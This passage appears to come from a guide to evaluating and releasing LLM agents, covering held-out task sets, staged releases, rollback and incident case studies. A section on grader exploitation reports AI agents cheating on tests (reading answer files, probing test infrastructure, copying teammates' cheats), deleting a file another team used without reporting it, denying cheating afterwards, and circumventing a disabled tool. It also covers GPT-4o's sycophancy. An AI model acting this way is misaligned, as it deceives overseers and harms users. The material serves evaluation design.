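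A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use even if nobody reads it, though more slowly. Suppose the shop tests four useless candidates on it each month, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gain. Over a year, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975^48 ≈ 70%. The shop should therefore use the held-out set only for candidates that have already passed on the development tasks, and count each use.

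Comparing gains on the development and held-out sets shows roughly how much the agent has been overfitted to the development set. Suppose that over six months the development score rises from 80 to 92 and the held-out score from 78 to 83. The best estimate of the true improvement is 5 points, and the other 7 look like overfitting. But with 100 tasks in each set, each gain has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the difference between the gains has a margin of √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11 points. The 7-point difference could therefore be chance, but it is still a reason to write more held-out tasks.

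### Agents that exploit the grader

Fresh tasks don't help if the agent passes them by cheating. Passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose is called *reward hacking*, and how often it happens depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

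Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A grader that checked only the free space would have passed the agent. The rates show that after a model upgrade, a higher score may partly reflect more cheating, but they depend on the scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they don't predict how often the shop's agent would cheat.

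Cheating can account for a large part of a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed without cheating. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions and reading answer files from the test infrastructure. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had with the ordinary prompt. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure.

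Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check either. AISI, the UK government body whose cybersecurity test came up earlier, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. AISI uses a second model to flag suspicious transcripts, tests that monitor on cheating people have already found, and has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results.

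The shop can make cheating harder by keeping grader code and expected answers on a machine the agent can't reach. An optimizer needs similar restrictions, because it could change the test instead of the agent. GUI-HARVEST's optimizer can edit only listed harness files and can't change the tasks, graders or time limits.

A planted shortcut makes some cheating easy to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to an established set of command-line tasks so that code can detect when an agent uses one, without a person or model judging the transcript. The shop could leave a manager's login for late refunds in a note the agent can read, and have the payment system log any use of it. This catches only the shortcuts somebody thought to plant, so transcript reading is still necessary.

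A task with no legitimate solution can also show whether an agent will work around its restrictions. AISI discovered this by accident when a misconfigured task turned out to be impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The shop could run a similar test by switching off the payment tool and asking the agent for a refund. The agent should tell the customer that the refund hasn't gone through. A new row in the payments table would mean that it had found a way around the tool. This test needs a sealed environment with no access to real payments.

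Edits can also exploit a grader even when the agent doesn't cheat during a trial. If a model grades the agent's explanations and gives higher scores to long apologies, an optimizer will eventually produce an agent that apologizes at length. Jarmak warns that a substitute measure can keep rising after real quality has peaked, and advises watching how the two relate. The shop can do this by having support staff grade 20 random passes at each release. If the model's grades keep improving and the staff's don't, the developers should stop optimizing against that grader.

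When the shop confirms that a trial passed by cheating, it should count the trial as a failure for that version and report the pass rate with and without the correction. It should also check the baseline's trials, as it would after correcting a grader.

Agents may also learn to cheat from a record of earlier attempts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". Agents were also tested on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record was also empty.

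That matters for optimizers, because many keep a log of rejected edits so that the model doesn't repeat them. Vaid didn't test harness optimizers, so cheats might not spread the same way there. Still, it would take little work to move confirmed cheats from the log the model reads to a separate one for people.

### Retiring and adding tasks

A task set needs regular changes, and each change affects the score. Suppose the shop takes out 20 tasks that every version has passed for months and adds 20 from recent conversations, of which the baseline passes eight. The baseline's score drops from 80 to 68, although the agent is the same. A candidate that scores 72 on the new set is 4 points better than the baseline, even though 72 is 8 points below the baseline's old score. Maiorano's question bank more than doubled in four weeks, so completion rates from the first and last weeks come from different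 tests.

The record of each run already includes the version of the set, so the shop can compare only scores from the same version. Whenever the set changes, the shop runs the baseline on the new version before it runs any candidate. Gray Swan publishes a log of changes to its tracker and keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in new models' training data. The shop should likewise keep its held-out tasks out of public code and out of the examples in its own prompts.

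The team should remove a task from the set if the policy behind it has changed, if nobody can fix its grader, or if its answer has leaked into the prompt. Tasks that always pass can move to a monthly run instead, because a later edit may still break them. Someone other than the next candidate's author should make these decisions before that candidate runs. Otherwise, people may be tempted to call tasks unfair because the candidate failed them. If the team finds a broken task during a comparison, it removes that task from the results of both versions.

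Replacing only part of the held-out set at a time makes it easier to track the agent's performance over the years. If the shop replaces 25 of its 100 held-out tasks each quarter, at a cost of $1,250, the other 75 appear in both the old and new sets and can be used to compare them. The retired tasks can move to the development set, where developers are allowed to read them.

To measure progress over longer periods, the shop can run last year's agent and the current one on today's tasks. This costs $80 and gives a single paired comparison with a margin of error of about 8 points, but it is possible only if the shop has kept the old harness and the provider still offers the old model. The shop could instead add up the gains measured at each release, but the total would be less precise. If three releases gained 4, 3 and 5 points on three versions of the set, and each gain has a margin of 8 points,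 the total is 12 points with a margin of √3 × 8 ≈ 14. The total is also likely to be too high, because the shop promotes only candidates that did well in their tests.

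## Releasing in stages, and what passing tests have missed

Even if the developer repairs the order-number candidate and it meets every limit on tasks that no developer has read, it could still work badly for customers, because the tests cover only the situations and qualities that somebody thought to include. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a detailed account of changes that passed their tests but made a product worse.

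### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the underlying models:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
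| Length limit in the prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained why in the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and after more complaints Anthropic restored the higher default.

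The removal of old reasoning was meant to save money and time. The model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made each edit. When a user leaves a session idle for more than an hour, the provider's cached copy of the conversation expires and the whole conversation counts as new input. Anthropic wanted the harness to drop the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also caused another cache miss, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

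This change passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's staff used it without catching the fault. The fault appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later reran its code-review tool on the change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the related code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. However, a test on one known bug is little evidence of how many unknown bugs a model would catch.

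Anthropic added the length limit because Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. The new instruction allowed up to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic ablated the prompt line by line on a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't give the size of that evaluation, and the worst of many results is partly due to chance, but a drop on both models is harder to explain that way.

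The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline, which Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who examined 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but a team can check for this kind of shift without a grader, by using code to count how many files an agent reads before it edits one.

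Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes meant for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will go through broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

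### An update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the release of a new version of a model rather than an edit to a harness. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that was more *sycophantic*, or eager to please, than the one before. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

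Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

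The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI arrived at this explanation after the fact and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

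OpenAI then made problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults formal reasons to block a launch, and began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. Indirect measures or testers' judgment can now block a launch even when user trials look good. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, described earlier, fits that policy.

### Whether a stricter threshold would have helped

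| Change | What went wrong | Would a stricter threshold have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | A trade-off that users rejected | Yes |
| Removal of old reasoning | No test reproduced the necessary condition | No |
| Length limit | The original evaluations missed the loss | Only with the broader set |
| GPT-4o update | No measure of sycophancy, and a human warning that OpenAI overruled | No |

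According to Anthropic, its tests showed slightly lower quality at medium effort, which became Claude Code's default. InfoQ's statement that internal evaluations failed to catch any of the three Claude Code problems therefore doesn't match Anthropic's account of this one. A rule against any loss of quality would have blocked the change, but it would also have blocked many trade-offs that users welcome. It would have been better to find out what users wanted before changing the default for everyone. Counting how many switch back is a poor way to do that, since most users stayed on medium even while people were complaining.

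No threshold could have caught the removal of old reasoning, because the tests didn't measure any effect from it. Catching the effect of the length limit required a broader set of evaluations and enough trials. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, and scores vary between runs as much as they did in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, detecting it reliably takes about four runs of each version on a 500-task set. At the prices quoted earlier, that costs roughly $6,000 to $7,000.

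With GPT-4o, the testers' unease was the only sign of trouble. OpenAI doesn't report how often such warnings had been unfounded, so outsiders can't judge how much weight this one deserved. A team can test a vague warning before deciding whether to release. If a support employee at the shop says that a candidate "gives in too easily", the shop can hold the release for a day and write ten tasks in which the customer insists on a refund that the policy forbids.

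### Edits that pass separately and fail together

Anthropic also blames a combination for the length limit's effect, since the new line did its damage alongside other prompt changes. The *interaction* between two edits is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects:

interaction = score with both − score with A − score with B + score with neither

Suppose the shop's baseline scores 80, edit A alone raises it to 84, and edit B alone raises it to 83. If the effects added up, both edits together would score 87. If they score 82 instead, the interaction is 82 − 84 − 83 + 80 = −5, and adding B to A lowers the score from 84 to 82.

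*Beneath the Surface* (2026) measured interactions of this kind in agents with automatically improved harnesses. On banking tasks, applying both parts of a revision together gained 6.3 points less than the sum of their separate gains in one case (interval 1.2 to 11.7) and 6.6 points less in another (0.6 to 12.6). Even so, the complete revision was more reliable than either part alone in six of eight cases.

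A change can also lower scores when tested alone but be part of a combination that raises them. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), shortening the stored conversation lowered a simple coding agent's scores by 4.86 and 3.85 points with two models. A full harness that combined this change with better tools, planning and other components scored 7.37 and 6.21 points above the simple agent. The full harness might have scored even higher without the shortening, so these results don't show that shortening became useful in combination.

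By contrast, *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) found little evidence of interactions between components. It tested all 32 combinations of five harness components with a small model on a question-answering benchmark. The sum of the components' separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between combinations, and adding terms for pairs of components made predictions for left-out combinations worse. The paper concludes that teams can assess components independently. That seems reasonable for choosing components but too optimistic for a release, because 32 averages are very few for estimating ten pairwise effects, so the test could easily miss moderate interactions.

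The shop can't test every pair of edits, because twenty edits make 190 pairs and measuring one interaction means running four versions for $160. On 100 tasks, the margin of error would be about √2 × 7.8 ≈ 11 points, too wide to detect an interaction of five points. Testing the whole release against the version in use is better because it measures the combined effect directly. OpenAI evaluated its combined update but still missed the fault because none of its tests measured sycophancy.

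### Running the candidate unseen

After a candidate passes the gate, a team can test it on real requests without affecting anyone. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) defines a *shadow deployment* as one where the candidate processes live traffic and the system logs its outputs but doesn't show them to users. Shadow deployment can reveal crashes, higher costs and kinds of request that the evaluation set lacks.

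In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tried a staged process on upgrades to a simulated robot arm. They report that shadow runs revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests missed. By the last of six rounds, 60% of activations were unsafe when new versions simply replaced old ones, compared with none under the staged process. Task success was lower with the staged process, at 67.4% instead of 72.9%. The researchers chose which faults the upgrades would contain, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many faults a shadow run would find in a support agent.

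Conversations are harder to shadow than single requests because the customer replies only to the baseline. If the baseline asks the shop's customer for an email address and the candidate asks for an order number, the candidate gets an email address, and later replies may not match its questions either. The shop can restart the candidate from the real conversation at each turn, but this tests only single steps, as replaying conversations does.

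The candidate must also not issue real refunds, or customers would receive two. Shadow runs of an agent with side effects therefore need simulated writes, and there are several ways to provide them:

- Block the write and log it. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a gateway treats any tool that doesn't declare itself read-only as one that may change data. In most tasks it answers such calls with an error, but an attempt to disclose a secret still counts as a disclosure. The error may change what the agent does next.
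- Write to a temporary copy. *Cordon* (2026) applies file changes to a private view that the agent's later reads consult, then discards the view if nobody approves the changes. It can't do this for tools that change data through channels it doesn't control, so it blocks those calls or records that they crossed the boundary.
- Have a model invent the tool's reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents that keeps each reply consistent with the conversation and earlier tool calls, without any database behind it.

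Invented tool replies can be quite realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the OpenAI forecasts described earlier, describes a test in which a second model compared pairs of coding-agent turns, one real and one with simulated tools. At first, the model mistook the simulated turn for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. After the simulator gained access to the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

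The shop needs a simpler setup. Its refund tool can write to a temporary payments table for each conversation, and its order tool can read that table along with the real records. Shadowing 10% of conversations for a week would cost about $93.

### A small share of real traffic

A *canary release* gives the new version to a few customers in real use. The baseline has to serve the other customers over the same days, because traffic changes too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt account for some of the variation within a model's life. Developers who compare the new version with last month's figures could easily blame it for a difference caused by a change in the customers.

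Commey advises giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. Whether that is long enough depends on how many conversations it covers. If the baseline succeeds at rate b, the candidate at rate c, and the candidate gets a share s of the traffic, the candidate needs roughly this many conversations for an 80% chance of revealing the drop:

conversations = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c(1 − c) + b(1 − b) × s/(1 − s)] / (b − c)²

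The shop handles about 333 requests a day, so a 5% share is 17. With a baseline success rate of 80%, the time needed is:

| Real drop | 5% of traffic | 10% of traffic | 25% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 days | 1.5 days | less than a day |
| 10 points | 10 days | 5 days | 2.5 days |
| 5 points | 37 days | 19 days | 9 days |
| 2 points | 212 days | 111 days | 53 days |

Commey's advice would give the shop between 17 and 67 conversations. With 17, it could detect a drop of about 35 points, and with 67, a drop of about 17 points. A company with a hundred times the traffic could detect a three-point drop in a day at 5%. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on updating machine-learning models, treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to test, which is sounder than copying another company's schedule.

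The table also assumes that the shop knows which live conversations succeeded, but live requests don't come with an expected answer. If the shop used the model grader from the earlier example, which passes half of all bad transcripts, a five-point drop would look like a drop of about two points. Detecting it at a 5% share would take more than four months. Repeat complaints and reversed refunds are better evidence, but they arrive days later.

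Some faults show up much sooner. If the candidate's average cost rose by half, about 40 conversations would reveal it, which takes two to three days. A single conversation is enough to reveal a payment to a stranger.

User ratings are a risky substitute for measures of success. GPT-4o's trial users liked the sycophantic version, and an agent that refunded all the shop's customers would get excellent ratings from them. The CARE system described in the first section compares live versions mainly on user satisfaction, so it could miss the same kind of fault.

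In *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft recommends setting thresholds and a minimum number of sessions in advance, then starting with 5% of new sessions and moving to 25%. The team holds the release at its current share until enough refunds have settled. For the shop, a few days at 5% can reveal a collapse or a rise in cost while few customers are affected, and nine days at 25% can then reveal a five-point drop.

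### Waiting periods and rollback

A waiting period keeps a candidate at one stage for a minimum time, even if its numbers already look good. Some faults take time to appear, such as those that depend on idle sessions or accumulated memories. They may also affect too few conversations to move the average. Suppose 5% of the shop's conversations resume after an hour, and a bug cuts success in those from 80% to 40%. The overall rate falls by two points, which would take 212 days to detect if the candidate handles 5% of conversations. If the shop measured resumed conversations separately, it would need about 12 of them, which would take 15 days.

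That works only if the team decides in advance to look at resumed conversations. A team that checks twenty groups afterwards should expect about one false alarm at the usual 5% significance level. With Claude Code's much larger traffic, a staged release that compared resumed sessions would probably have exposed the reasoning bug quickly.

AWS recommends connecting alarms to an automatic rollback that restores the previous version within minutes. This works well for sudden, unambiguous faults, such as crashes, repeated payments or a jump in cost. A noisy success rate is a poor trigger, because checking it every day will eventually reject a harmless candidate. The alarm should also compare the candidate with the baseline over the same hour. Otherwise, an outage at the payment provider could trigger a rollback that doesn't fix the problem.

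*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that every canary needs a stated stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. If the team edits the candidate during the canary, the edited version normally counts as a new candidate. The paper also suggests that agents that can change records should run in shadow mode or with human approval before they act freely. At the shop, an employee could approve each of the candidate's first 50 refunds.

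Restoring the old prompt may not be enough to restore the old agent, because the previous version may also depend on an older search index or set of tool definitions. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* therefore recommends rolling back the whole configuration together. In Microsoft's system, conversations that began on the new version stay on it until they finish or the team stops them. A rollback doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out, so the shop needs a list of every refund the candidate issued for staff to check. It should also delete any false memories the candidate saved.

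AWS advises teams to trigger a rollback deliberately before they need one. In Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after an upgrade.

### Turning a live failure into a task

The example in Microsoft's guide is a refund agent that submits a refund again after a timeout, much as the shop's agent did with the two $35 refunds. The failure becomes a task in these steps:

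1. Automatic checks on live traffic flag the repeated payment call.
2. An engineer rules out causes that an edit to the agent wouldn't fix, such as an outage, a change in the mix of requests or a new version of the grader.
3. The Foundry platform samples recent transcripts, filters out near-duplicates and removes private details.
4. A reviewer adds the correct outcome, including the order, the refund and its status. The agent's original reply stays on file as a record of what happened.
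5. The team rebuilds the starting state with simulated tools and a database it can reset, so that each new version makes its own calls.
6. Code fails any trial with more than one refund submission, or with a claim about the refund that the payment records contradict.

The team then adds the task either to the data used for improving the agent or to the held-out set. Microsoft advises keeping all requests from one incident in the same set. If an outage caused two double refunds and the team put one in each set, a developer could fix the held-out case by reading the other.

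The example uses synthetic data, and Microsoft reports no measurements of whether the process leads to better releases. The team still has to supply the simulated tools, the correct outcomes and the release rule, and to route the traffic. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), the part that proposes and ranks edits is still in preview. Microsoft also describes how the airline Gulf Air generated about 10,000 candidate questions and tested selected ones, generally in batches of 100, before two agents went live on November 9, 2026. Human reviewers found problems that the original tests had missed, but Microsoft gives no success rates.

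Automatic checks catch only the problems they were written to detect, so the shop also needs reports from people. If employees approve refunds during the canary, each rejection can become a test case. Microsoft's *Build active learning from human feedback* suggests sampling 100 rejections with a clear reason and saving the customer's request, the agent's proposed action and the correct action for each. It also suggests blocking any prompt that fails a case from a recent rejection. The shop should rerun a failed case before blocking the prompt, as it does for other regression tasks, unless the agent's action was a forbidden payment.

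A task copied from a live failure has to reproduce the condition that caused it. To catch a bug like the one in Claude Code, the simulated customer would have to give an email address, leave for two hours, then come back and continue the conversation for several turns. The harness was supposed to clear old reasoning only once, when the customer returned, so a task that ended after the first reply would pass despite the bug.
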